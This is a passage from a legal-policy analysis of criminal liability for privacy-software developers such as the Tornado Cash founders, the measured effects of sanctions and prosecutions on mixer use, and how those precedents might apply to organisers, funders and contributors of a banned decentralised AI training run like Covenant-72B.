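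Daniel would probably win under *Grokster*, because he only ignored a victim's email. He would be in much more trouble if the email had come from a thief who wanted to hide a larger sum and he had replied with instructions.

### Passive help

In the next important case, the family of Nawras Alassaf, whom an Islamic State gunman killed at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group. The family said the companies knew that Islamic State members used their services to recruit and raise money, but did too little to remove them and recommended their posts to other users. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies. According to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that liability for aiding requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrongdoing. The companies had not given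 the Islamic State any special treatment, and their services were only remotely connected to the attack.

The Court described most of what the companies had done as a failure to act. Failing to rescue a drowning stranger is usually not a crime, but it may be for a lifeguard on duty, whose job is to help. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* criticises the ruling and quotes the Court's remark that once the algorithms were running, the companies "stood back and watched". A program that keeps recommending posts is still doing something, and so is a website that keeps helping people make deposits. Storm's refusal to shut the site down can likewise be called an act or an omission, so the distinction is less decisive than either side would like.

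*Taamneh* also left some doubt about the mental element. Mentzer (2025), in the Columbia Law Review, sorts readings of the case into three tests, called pure knowledge, true purpose and intent to facilitate. For example, a taxi driver might learn on the way that his passengers are going to rob a bank, and still take them there for the normal fare. On a natural reading of the labels, he meets the pure knowledge test, but fails the true purpose test if he doesn't care whether they get any money. Whether he intended to facilitate the robbery is debatable, since he meant to get them to the bank, but only for the fare.

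The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) applied similar principles when Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The makers knew that some dealers sold guns illegally, but Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that they helped with. The Court repeated a rule from a 1938 criminal case that a helper must take part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". It added that failing to act is rarely enough unless the law imposes a separate duty to act. Someone who helps with crimes in general, rather than a specific one, can be liable only if the help is pervasive, systemic and culpable.

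### Cox v. Sony

At the April 2026 hearing, Storm's lawyers invoked *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), which the U.S. Supreme Court had decided two weeks earlier. Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for the record companies sent it 163,148 notices that customers' connections had been used for piracy. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for piracy, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

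All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to the piracy. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement, as in *Grokster*, or offered a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026), a post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, predicted that defendants in trademark cases would try to borrow the ruling. Storm's lawyers are trying to extend it to criminal law.

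Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought Thomas's rule too generous. She wrote that it would let a provider sell a connection, without liability, to a customer who says a more scrupulous company cut him off for piracy. She would have kept a third way to prove intent, which is to show that the defendant knew for certain that his help would be used to commit a wrong. For example, if someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, a court may find that he intended to help with the shooting, even if he hoped that nobody would be hurt.

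In Sotomayor's view, Cox escaped liability because it knew too little. A notice identified a connection but not a person, so the pirate might have been anyone in the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. Daniel has the same defence after the woman's first email. But Sotomayor's reasoning would support liability if the woman wrote again to say that the thief would deposit the rest of her coins tomorrow from a particular address, and Daniel personally submitted the thief's withdrawal for a fee, knowing whose it was. Under Thomas's rule, a copyright owner in the same position would still have to show that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service with no substantial lawful use.

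Prosecutors replied that a civil copyright ruling does not govern a criminal conspiracy, which seems legally correct. Thomas was reluctant to extend liability partly because the Copyright Act does not expressly punish people for helping infringers, whereas Congress has expressly made conspiracy a crime. The section 1960 charge also accused Storm of agreeing with his colleagues to run their own business, so prosecutors did not have to treat him as his customers' accomplice.

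The reply is less convincing as a matter of fairness, since it would be odd to imprison a programmer for knowledge too weak to make a company pay damages. Prosecutors also can't easily dismiss the gun makers' case, because the Court relied on criminal law in deciding it. But that case doesn't settle Storm's, because aiding a crime and conspiring to commit one are separate forms of liability.

Two older rulings on conspiracy are probably better guides than *Cox*. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that merchants who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers had not joined the distillers' conspiracy merely because they knew what the buyers were making. Three years later, in *Direct Sales v. United States*, it upheld the conviction of a mail-order company that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could have lawfully prescribed. The company had encouraged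 large orders with discounts and kept supplying him for years. The Court also stressed that morphine, unlike sugar, was a restricted product, so the seller had more reason to suspect the buyer.

Tornado Cash falls between the two. Anyone could lawfully use it until August 2022, which makes it more like sugar. But the founders kept the website running throughout the Ronin laundering and owned tokens that could gain value from it. That looks more like the long relationship in *Direct Sales*, except that the founders never dealt directly with the thieves or offered them a discount.

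### Justice Department policy

The Justice Department changed its policy while these cases were in court. *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution” of Digital Assets* (Cohen, Wible and colleagues) describes a memorandum that Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche sent to federal prosecutors on 7 April 2025. He told them to stop using criminal cases to impose rules on digital assets and to leave that to regulators. He also told them not to target mixers for their users' acts or for "unwitting violations of regulations".

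Covington's *Three Things for Digital Assets Firms and Financial Institutions to Know* (2025) explains that, under the memorandum, prosecutors could still charge someone with breaking licensing or registration rules if he knew about the requirement and wilfully ignored it. This is more lenient than ordinary criminal law, in which ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. Prosecutors dropped branch (B) against Storm because of the memorandum.

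Blanche made an exception for investigations that fit the department's priorities, which included hacking and terrorism. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ's New Crypto Crime Guidance Muddies the Prosecutorial Waters* argued that two of the memorandum's aims seemed to conflict. The exception is wide. Prosecutors most want to pursue the mixers that hackers use, so they could often fit a case within it.

When Matthew Galeotti announced the policy on branch (C) to a cryptocurrency audience in Wyoming on 21 August 2025, he also said that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime. The department would still prosecute developers who meant to help criminals. The policy on branch (C) helped developers much more than this statement did. Taken literally, the statement changed very little, because prosecutors had never admitted to charging anyone for writing code innocently.

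Federal prosecutors have to follow Blanche's memorandum while it remains in effect, and their superiors can enforce it. Galeotti's statement indicates which cases the criminal division will approve. Neither binds a judge, a jury or a state prosecutor, and a defendant generally can't have a charge dismissed by showing that prosecutors broke department policy. Coin Center's *To end regulation by prosecution, drop these three cases* welcomed the memorandum but warned that it would not bind future administrations. The group was supporting a lawsuit by Michael Lewellen, a developer who wanted to publish his software without risking prosecution. The memorandum gives him limited protection, since a later administration could charge him over what he publishes now.

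The decision to retry Storm is consistent with the wording of these policies, because neither remaining charge is about registration, the case involves North Korean hackers, and prosecutors say Storm had ill intent. The decision is harder to reconcile with the policies' spirit, because the evidence of his intent has already failed to persuade one jury and much of the case concerns what other people did with the mixer. The department has promised not to punish developers for their users' acts, but prosecutors can get around that promise by describing a developer's response to those acts as his own crime.

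### Which standard is fairest?

A recklessness standard would catch too many developers. Every successful privacy tool attracts some criminals, and its developer will sooner or later get an email like Daniel's. Victims can fairly reply that a cheap filter might have saved them, and that someone who profits from a tool should bear part of the harm it causes. But years later, a jury would decide whether the risk was justified after hearing from the victims and probably not from the many users the tool protected. Cautious developers would abandon useful projects long before a court could find the risk justified.

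Conditional intent has the same weakness when a court infers acceptance from a developer's continued improvements to his product. Protos quotes Patrick Wilson of the Solana Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, who complained that lawful work can become illegitimate once criminals use a tool at some unspecified scale. His complaint was about the American case, but it applies even better to the Dutch one.

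A standard that requires purpose would convict too few developers. Its defenders value it because developers can understand it and because it protects inventions whose good uses take time to appear. In 1976, for example, many people would not have known what a video recorder was for. But an operator who knows whose stolen money he is moving, and wants only his fee, is hardly less dangerous than one who also wants the thief to succeed. A rule that convicts only developers who put their intentions in writing also mostly rewards developers for leaving them unwritten.

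It seems fairest to require either purpose or knowledge of a particular crime, followed by further help that the developer could have withheld. Wilful blindness should count as knowledge. Daniel would be innocent after the first email. He would be guilty if he kept submitting withdrawals for a thief he could identify, but not merely because an immutable contract kept accepting the thief's deposits.

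This rule has a drawback, because a developer can design a service so that he never learns who is using it. Grokster's programs worked that way, and so does every good privacy tool. Courts could punish developers who choose such a design to serve criminals, but they would need evidence of that motive beyond the design itself. Some guilty developers would go free for lack of such evidence, but that is probably better than treating privacy as evidence of guilt.

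Under such a rule, the case against Storm would depend mainly on what he did in the weeks after the Ronin theft, when he knew who the thieves were. The government would have to prove that he kept helping them through something he could still withhold, such as the website. General evidence that criminals liked Tornado Cash would matter much less.

No court has considered these standards under a ban on large AI training runs, but they would probably separate people in similar ways. Many programmers maintain ordinary tools for training models, and under a recklessness standard, a single email reporting that strangers had used such a tool in a banned run could put its maintainers at risk of prosecution. If the law required purpose, a consultant who knowingly spent months fixing an illegal run could argue in his defense that he only wanted to be paid.

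## Do prosecutions reach the people and stop the software?

Rules about what a developer knew or intended matter only if a government can bring him to court. Even then, a conviction may leave the software as useful to criminals as before. The Tornado Cash pools, for example, accept deposits whether or not its developers are in prison.

### The three founders

The legal fates of the three founders of Tornado Cash have depended heavily on where they were. American agents could arrest Storm in Washington State, and the Dutch could try Pertsev because he lived near Amsterdam. American prosecutors charged Semenov, the third founder, alongside Storm, but nobody has announced his arrest since, and he has not stood trial.

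A US federal court can't normally begin a trial without the defendant, so the charges against Semenov stay open. If he is in Russia, he may never face them, because the Russian constitution forbids extraditing citizens. Even so, Americans may not deal with him while he is on the sanctions list, and he risks arrest if he travels to a country that extradites people to the United States. Portuguese police arrested one of the Samourai developers this way.

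An international ban on large training runs would have the same gap. States that joined could prosecute people on their own territory or extradite them to each other, but an organiser in a country that stayed out might be as hard to reach as Semenov.

### Where does an online crime take place?

Even when the defendant is in custody, the US Constitution requires prosecutors to bring the case where the crime happened. This venue rule is much harder to apply to a program that a developer writes in one state, that runs on computers all over the world and that a thief uses from another country than it is to a bank robbery. Prosecutors tend to argue that the crime also happened where it had effects or where a supporting payment passed through. Defendants answer that a website reaches every district, so this argument would let the government try its owner wherever it expected the friendliest judges.

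Venue is easier to prove than guilt. According to Venable, prosecutors only need to show that part of the crime more likely than not took place in the district. They still failed to prove venue against Eisenberg, the trader whose conviction a New York judge threw out. Working from Puerto Rico, he had opened two accounts on Mango Markets, a decentralised exchange, used one to buy futures contracts from the other, and then manipulated the price of the token the contracts were based on.

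In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for another defendant on venue. Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, had falsified a document to mislead FBI investigators in San Francisco. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the justices held unanimously that the government had to try him where he falsified the document, not where the investigators were.

That decision interpreted a different statute from those in Storm's case, and prosecutors can bring a conspiracy case wherever any conspirator took a step to carry out the plan. But the ruling came two months after the hearing on Storm's motion, and it may make Judge Failla more sceptical of links to New York that depend on other people, such as a hacked exchange's lawyer. The founders' payment for a cloud service is less open to that objection because they made it themselves.

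The government won the Bitcoin Fog case. Agents arrested Roman Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, at Los Angeles International Airport in April 2021, and prosecutors tried him in Washington, D.C. In 2024 a jury convicted him of conspiring to launder money and of breaking money transmission laws, and the judge sentenced him to 150 months in prison. His appeal focused on whether he could be tried in Washington. The appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026, finding that prosecutors had adequately tied his conduct to the city and that the forensic evidence linking him to Bitcoin Fog was reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

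During the investigation, undercover agents in Washington sent bitcoin through the mixer. If that is enough to establish venue, prosecutors can bring a case against an online service in almost any district by having an agent there use it. The constitutional rule would then give almost no protection to anyone who runs a public website. The tactic would help the government much less against someone who only published code, because there would be no service for an agent to use.

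Sterlingov was in a very different position from an open-source author. The Rage describes Bitcoin Fog as a custodial mixer, so its operator controlled the customers' coins. By the government's count, it handled about $336 million, including $78 million connected to darknet markets. *Operator of 'Bitcoin Fog' Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, says he was convicted of operating the mixer, and the forensic evidence mattered because he denied being the operator. The appeal therefore shows that prosecutors can reach a foreigner who runs an online service and then visits the United States, but it does not help them argue that writing a mixer is a crime.

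No court has decided where a decentralised training run takes place. The calculations would happen on the participants' computers, so prosecutors could probably bring a case in any district where one of those computers was. That argument would be stronger than the one they had against Eisenberg, because the training itself would be the banned conduct.

### The fall in use after August 2022

Every deposit into Tornado Cash is public, so researchers can measure how its use changed after the government acted. The most careful study is *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It counts transactions with the ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell by 74% after the sanctions of August 2022, from 1,184 to 307. The number of new depositing addresses fell from about 297 a week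 to about 70.

Studies of the first few weeks found an even steeper drop. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) found that daily deposits fell by about 83%, and *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis by Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, puts the fall at about 90% within two months. But people never stopped using Tornado Cash. Between 9 August and 1 October 2022, 487 addresses deposited about 47,000 ether, worth some $63 million.

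The government achieved this without changing the pools' code, by deterring people and companies that could be identified and found and had something to lose. The main websites went offline, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked transfers involving the mixer. Ethermine, the company that had added the most Tornado Cash transactions to Ethereum's ledger, refused to process any more. Seven of the ten largest relayers stopped permanently.

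Falling cryptocurrency prices are a poor explanation for the drop. Prices crashed in the spring of 2022, yet more people deposited into the pools between April and June than in any earlier quarter. Pertsev's arrest is much harder to rule out as a cause, because Dutch authorities detained him two days after the sanctions and none of the studies can separate the effects of the two events.

Brownworth and colleagues' finding about builders has a similar problem. Builders are specialised companies that assemble most of the batches of transactions added to Ethereum's ledger. In late August 2023, most of the large builders stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues attribute this to the trial judge's ruling in *Van Loon* on 17 August, which upheld the sanctions. But prosecutors announced the charges against Storm and Semenov six days after that ruling, so the builders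 may have been reacting to an arrest instead of the ruling.

Tornado Cash survived the withdrawal of other builders because one large company, Titan Builder, kept accepting its transactions. A builder that refuses a transaction only delays it until another accepts it. Brownworth and colleagues found that batches containing Tornado Cash transactions paid lower fees than others, and concluded that the companies that kept accepting them acted on principle. Some may have, but a company that never checked what it was processing would produce the same data.

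### Did the later arrests and convictions matter?

The effects of Storm's arrest and the two convictions are easier to distinguish from those of the sanctions, which came well before them. The table shows daily averages calculated from Bitquery's counts of Ethereum deposits.

| Period | Deposits per day | Events |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2022 | 247 | Last full quarter before the sanctions |
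| October to December 2022 | 33 | First full quarter after the sanctions and Pertsev's arrest |
| April to June 2023 | 45 | Last full quarter before Storm's arrest |
| January to June 2024 | 51 | Dutch court convicts Pertsev in May |
| July to December 2024 | 43 | Appeals court rules against the sanctions in November |
| January to June 2025 | 77 | Treasury lifts the sanctions in March |
| July to December 2025 | 159 | New York jury convicts Storm in August |
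| January to June 2026 | 162 | |
| 1 July to 12 August 2026 | 358 | |

Deposits were slightly higher in the months after Storm's arrest than before it. They fell by about 14% after Pertsev's conviction, which is within the mixer's normal variation, and doubled in the half-year when the jury convicted Storm. Lifting the sanctions had a much clearer effect. In April 2025, the first full month afterwards, deposits rose by 69% and the number of depositing wallets by 134%, although ether had just fallen to its lowest price in two years.

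The most likely reason is that the sanctions threatened users, while the prosecutions threatened developers. An American who put ether into the pools in 2023 was breaking the law both before and after Storm's arrest. The arrest may also have frightened few users because the most cautious ones had already left.

*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports that Tornado Cash activity on Ethereum and two other blockchains fell by more than 90% within a month of the sanctions and did not rebound when the Treasury lifted them, whereas Bitquery found growth. The paper's data end on 19 June 2025, less than three months after the sanctions ended and before most of that growth.

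Some of the study's figures for Ethereum also contradict each other. It reports that the pools averaged more than 3,800 deposits a week before the sanctions, but only about 202,000 deposits in their whole history. At 3,800 a week, the pools would have passed that total in little more than a year, and they had been running for more than two and a half years when the sanctions began. The study also reports that balances kept falling after March 2025, but its totals of deposits and withdrawals imply that about 148,000 ether remained in June 2025, far more than the 88,000 Bitquery counted at the end of September 2022. Brownworth and colleagues likewise found that by the end of 2023 balances had recovered in every pool except the largest.

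Cristodaro and colleagues found that use of Tornado Cash fell about as steeply on the two blockchains with weaker ties to the United States as on the third. They suggest that this is because wallets use the same compliance software on all three. They acknowledge that they had no similar mixer, unaffected by the sanctions, to compare it with. Without one, nobody can say exactly how much of the fall the government caused.

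### Who left and who stayed

Recent record deposit counts exaggerate how popular Tornado Cash has become. In July 2026 it received 11,419 deposits, more than in any earlier month, but almost two thirds were for 0.1 ether, the smallest amount the pools accept. These small deposits made up less than 1% of the money. Bitquery estimates that about a third fewer people use the mixer than before the sanctions. The hundred largest wallets now supply 42% of the ether, up from 24%.

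The balance in the pools also reached a record in late 2025. ForkLog's *Tornado Cash TVL Reaches Historic High Near $1.2 Billion* reports that more than 20 wallets linked to a single exchange moved over 116,000 ether into the mixer over a few days. Part of the balance was therefore one customer's money, which makes it a weaker sign than usual that each user is hiding in a large crowd.

Cambridge Judge Business School found that the share of depositors who had received their funds from a centralised exchange, where customers usually have to show identification, fell from about 14% before the sanctions to below 3% afterwards. The analysts conclude that legitimate users fled while criminals adapted. The claim that legitimate users fled is well supported, but the figures probably overstate it because some exchanges had begun to block transfers to the mixer, and an honest user could get around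 this by sending the money through an extra wallet first.

Many privacy-seekers seem to have moved to Railgun, a rival that checks deposits against lists of stolen funds and rejects matches. Its share of transactions among the Ethereum privacy programs the analysts tracked rose from 13% in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. This is arguably the best result the government could have hoped for, since honest users kept some privacy and thieves had fewer people to hide among. But average daily transactions across all such programs on Ethereum's main network were 48% lower under the sanctions than before them, so many people may have stopped using privacy tools altogether.

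Thieves still use Tornado Cash. In April 2026, hackers stole about $270 million from Drift, another decentralised exchange, which blamed North Korean intelligence. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026) reports that on 23 July the hacker put $44 million into Tornado Cash in under two hours, about three quarters of the money deposited that day. *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* (Barrington, 2026) reports that in November the hacker sent another $61.6 million in two hours and still held about $195 million.

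So North Korea's hackers could still use the mixer after four years of sanctions, arrests and convictions, though these may have made it less useful to them. A thief who supplies three quarters of a day's deposits stands out, and investigators can look for large withdrawals soon afterwards. Deposit counts can't show how often this identifies the thief's withdrawals.

### PGP and the size of the crowd

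PGP offers less precise evidence, because nobody could count its users. It kept spreading throughout the three years the government investigated Zimmermann. Programmers in New Zealand and the Netherlands had already helped write its second version, and in 1994 MIT began distributing a newer version for free. The investigation may have discouraged some companies from building PGP into their products, but it also gave the program a lot of publicity. Nobody knows whether PGP would have spread faster without the investigation.

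PGP was also harder to weaken than Tornado Cash. Two people can exchange encrypted messages just as safely even if everyone else stops using the program. In a mixer like Tornado Cash, every user who leaves makes the others easier to identify, which gives them a reason to leave too.

Published model weights are more like PGP, because anyone who downloads a copy can use it alone. A decentralised training run is more like a mixer, because it depends on how many people take part. If the volunteers' computers were all equally fast and nine tenths of the volunteers left, the run would take at least ten times as long. Legal pressure on ordinary participants might therefore do more to stop such a run than prosecuting the person who wrote its code. This is a guess based on how the technologies work, as no government has tried it.

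### Have developers stopped working?

Civil-liberties groups often warn that these cases will drive programmers away from privacy software. The EFF told the trial judge in *Van Loon* that the sanctions had already had a chilling effect on some developers. He replied that the sanctions restricted work on open-source code only if it amounted to a transaction with the mixer. Despite that legal reassurance, a programmer who has read about Storm's arrest may still stop working on such code.

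Nobody seems to have measured how many developers stopped after the arrests. The closest study, *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024), examined what happened after GitHub restricted its services in certain countries in 2019. It analyzed about 156,000 user profiles and 41 million activity records and found that many of the affected developers managed to keep working. After GitHub lifted restrictions for some communities, including Iran's, in 2021, developers there returned to the site. But these developers had lost access to some services because of where they lived and did not risk prison for what they wrote, so their persistence is weak evidence about how programmers respond to prosecutions.

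A few companies did pull back after police arrested the Samourai developers in April 2024. The company behind Wasabi, a rival bitcoin wallet, shut down its mixing service that June. ACINQ, a French company, withdrew its Phoenix wallet from American app stores and brought it back in April 2025, the month the Justice Department softened its policy. Phoenix is not a mixer, so its withdrawal is a good example of the harm critics predicted. Wasabi's decision is harder to judge, because prosecutors want people to stop running mixers that criminals use. Even with a complete count of the developers who quit, researchers would have to separate useful projects from services the law was meant to discourage.

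Two companies are too few to show that a whole field has shrunk, and no one can count the programs that people decided not to write. The advocates' prediction is unproven but plausible, especially for small teams that could not afford a defence like Storm's.

The evidence is an even weaker guide to whether prosecutions would deter banned AI training. Deposit counts measure the behaviour of users, who could easily switch from Tornado Cash to Railgun. The organisers of a banned training run would be a much smaller group, and some might care about the project enough to risk prison. Others would be employees or company directors, who usually have more to lose than an anonymous depositor and may be easier to deter.

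A ban on building superintelligence would also need to be more effective than action against mixers. A large fall in a mixer's use makes money laundering harder, even if some thieves keep using it. But a ban that deterred nine groups out of ten would still fail if the tenth had enough chips.

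## Who could be charged over a banned decentralised training run

No government appears to have made it a crime to train an AI model above a certain size, so no court has had to decide who is responsible for an illegal run. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that a startup trained over the internet with a changing group of strangers, in what was then the largest run of its kind. The run was lawful, and nobody has accused the participants of a crime. This section considers how the precedents might apply to a similar run under a ban, and its conclusions are analysis, not settled law.

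### How the run worked

Covenant AI launched the run on 12 September 2025 and let anyone with enough hardware join. Each participant, or peer, kept a complete copy of the model on at least eight of Nvidia's powerful B200 chips. The peer trained its copy for 20 minutes on its own share of the training text, then uploaded a heavily compressed summary of how the parameters had changed. All the peers then downloaded the best summaries, averaged them and updated their copies, so that every copy matched again. This exchange took about 70 seconds, and then the next round began.

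A participant called the validator chose which summaries to use. Its software tested a sample of them to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether a peer's changes helped more on the text assigned to that peer than on other text, because a peer that had copied another's work would show no such difference. On average, 24.4 peers submitted changes in each round and the validator accepted 16.9. At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run.

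The validator posted the peers' scores on Bittensor, a blockchain that rewards AI work with tokens, and the network paid the peers according to those scores. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the system, in which each peer's share was proportional to the square of the gap between its score and the lowest score. If three peers scored 0, 1 and 2, they received nothing, 20% and 80%. This encouraged people to enter one powerful machine instead of several weak ones. Peers did not have to apply or prove their identity.

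Although anyone could join the run, Covenant AI made the important decisions. It chose the model's size and most of its training text. When fewer peers took part than it had planned for, it lengthened the schedule, and when progress stalled, it changed the settings. If peers found ways to work faster, it shortened the time they had for each round, according to its progress report, *Checkpoint-One*. By Kryś and colleagues' definitions, the run was not fully decentralised, because it had a coordinator as well as community hardware.

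Covenant AI offers the weights of Covenant-72B on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, slightly above the 65.6% scored by Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2-70B. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark thought people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

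### The run under an imagined ban

A common estimate of the computation in a training run is six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. About two of the six go into making a prediction, and about four into working out how to correct the parameters afterwards. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, and the peers trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

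6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

That is just under half the level at which the draft MIRI agreement would ban training outright, but 48 times the level above which it would require approval. Training the same model on about 2.3 trillion tokens would have reached the level for a ban.

Suppose the United States and the Netherlands had both turned these limits into criminal law, making it an offence to knowingly conduct a run above 10²² FLOP without approval. A run like Covenant-72B would break this law because it had no approval. It probably would not have been approved, since the draft requires inspectors to approve a run on site, and this one had dozens of sites belonging to people who had not identified themselves.

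The table shows whether each of the four views would hold a person responsible, assuming that he or she had only one role.

| Role | Code is speech | Running a service is conduct | Building a tool can be the crime | Dangerous methods should stay unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the algorithm | No | No | Only if the author designed it for illegal runs | Yes, if the law prohibits the method |
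| Maintainer of the training library | No | Only for knowingly helping this run | Not for a general library, but perhaps for software built for such runs | Yes, for publishing a prohibited method |
| Organiser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Funder or token issuer | Only for joining the plan | Yes, for helping to manage the run or knowingly paying for it | Yes, for accepting a considerable chance that the money would pay for an illegal run | Yes, for knowingly funding it |
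| Contributor of computers | Yes, if they knew the run was illegal | Yes, if they knew the run was illegal | Yes, if they accepted a considerable chance that it was | Yes, if they knew the run was illegal |
| Host of the weights | No | Only if the run itself depended on the hosting | Perhaps, for knowingly hosting copies that the run needed | Yes, if the law also bans distributing the weights |
| Downloader | No | No | No | Not for using the model, but yes for large-scale further training |

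One person can have several roles. Some of Covenant AI's researchers invented the training method, wrote the software and helped run the project. A prosecutor could use all of that work as evidence, just as prosecutors used Storm's programming.

### Authors and maintainers

Covenant AI's method, SparseLoCo, builds on DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. The DiLoCo researchers are a good example of authors with no other role, since they did not take part in the Covenant run. Their method also has many ordinary uses, such as helping large companies link their own data centres, reuse older chips or keep training when some machines fail. Even a court that followed the Pertsev judgment would have trouble finding that the researchers had accepted a stranger's illegal run.

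Only supporters of research limits would want to prosecute researchers for publishing training methods, and charges could cover only papers published after the ban. The US Constitution forbids Congress to punish people for acts that were legal at the time, and Dutch law has the same rule. A ban on publication could slow further improvements but could not make the methods behind Covenant-72B secret, because DiLoCo and SparseLoCo are both public already.

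Maintainers vary more than authors do. Much of the world's AI research depends on PyTorch, a free library of training software. Its maintainers know that somebody may misuse it, but they are like the merchants in *Falcone* who sold sugar to distillers. They would become accomplices only if they did more, such as knowingly fixing a problem for the organiser of an illegal run.

Someone who maintains Gauntlet, the software that scored the peers, is closer to the run. Gauntlet exists to let strangers train one model together, and under a ban, people might use it mainly for unapproved runs. But it also works for small models, and in 2025 its developers used it to train one with 1.2 billion parameters. Judging by the amount of text they expected peers to process, that run took roughly 10²¹ FLOP, about a tenth of the level that would need approval. A court that applied conditional intent would therefore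 have to ask what share of Gauntlet's users broke the law, as the Dutch judges did with Tornado Cash's deposits. It would be unfair to use figures from years after the maintainer wrote the code.

### The organiser

Prosecutors had to connect Storm and Pertsev to money that other people had stolen. The organiser of a banned training run is a principal rather than a helper, because the training itself is illegal, so a prosecutor does not need to prove that anyone misused the finished model.

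All four views would hold the organiser responsible. Even people who regard code as speech would do so, because he is using the program and not just publishing it. American law also treats a person as a principal if he wilfully causes someone else to commit a prohibited act, so the organiser could be charged even though the peers' computers performed the calculations.

His best defence would be that he did not know how large the run was. Covenant AI could not count the tokens exactly, because the peers sent back only their changes to the model. It estimated the total from the number of peers, the recommended settings and the rate of failed uploads. Such an estimate could easily be wrong by 20%, which would matter for a run close to a legal limit, but this one would have to be almost 50 times too high for the run to have used less than 10²² FLOP. A jury would be unlikely to believe that he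 had honestly made so large a mistake.

An organiser might also start the run, hand control to the participants and leave, as the founders of Tornado Cash did with their pools. This would help him less than it helped them. The founders could say that the pools were lawful when they gave up control and that the thefts came later. An organiser who deliberately starts a run knowing it will exceed the limit has already taken a step towards the crime, and in the United States he can be guilty of conspiracy before the run passes the limit. If he had planned a small, lawful run and the participants enlarged it after he left, he should not be liable for their decision.

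### Funders and token issuers

An investor who pays for an illegal run knowing what it is can be part of a conspiracy, even if he does none of the technical work, but someone who bought shares in the company years earlier is not. Tokens make it harder to tell who is paying whom, as a dispute at Bittensor in April 2026 showed.

Covenant AI announced that it was leaving the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, claimed that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had never given up control of the network and had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's projects, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Steeves denied that he could suspend payments. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) quotes him as saying that he had only sold some tokens linked to the projects, worth less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's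 teams. Every purchase or sale of such tokens changes how the network divides its rewards, and he said he had no more power over this than anyone else.

Under a ban, this disagreement could decide a criminal case. If one person can cut off payment to an illegal run and knowingly lets it continue, he looks like an employer who keeps paying the staff. If the payments follow automatically from thousands of trades, most token holders have done nothing that resembles joining a crime, although their trades help determine who gets paid. Dare also made the wider claim that Steeves controls the three-person group that manages upgrades to the network, and Steeves did not respond to it. A prosecutor would want to know whether that claim is true, since someone who can change the software may be able to change the payments.

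The tokens would be stronger evidence than they were against Storm. His TORN could gain value when people used the mixer, but honest users contributed to that too. In a banned run, the network would pay peers specifically for the illegal work. A token issuer who set up those payments for that purpose would struggle to argue that the profits were incidental.

### People who lend their computers

A person who lends a computer to a training run may know very little about the run, because each machine receives some text, trains for a while and sends back its changes. Whether the run is legal depends on a total across all the machines, which no single machine records. Someone who deposits ether in a mixer, by contrast, knows where that money came from.

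In this case the contributors could have worked out how much compute the run would use, because Covenant AI published the model's size and a target of at least 1.2 trillion tokens while the run was under way. Those figures imply about 5.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Another organiser might keep them secret or change them later. Suppose people join a run to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, which takes about 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP and needs no approval. If the organiser then triples the amount of text, the run passes 10²² FLOP, and a contributor who left her machine running while on holiday is now part of an illegal run without knowing it.

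Counting each computer separately would not solve this problem, because the typical contributor to a run far above the limit would have broken no law. Divided equally among 70 contributors, the computation in Covenant-72B comes to about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP each, below the level that needs approval. The draft sensibly counts the training run as a whole, but then it matters what each contributor knew about the whole run.

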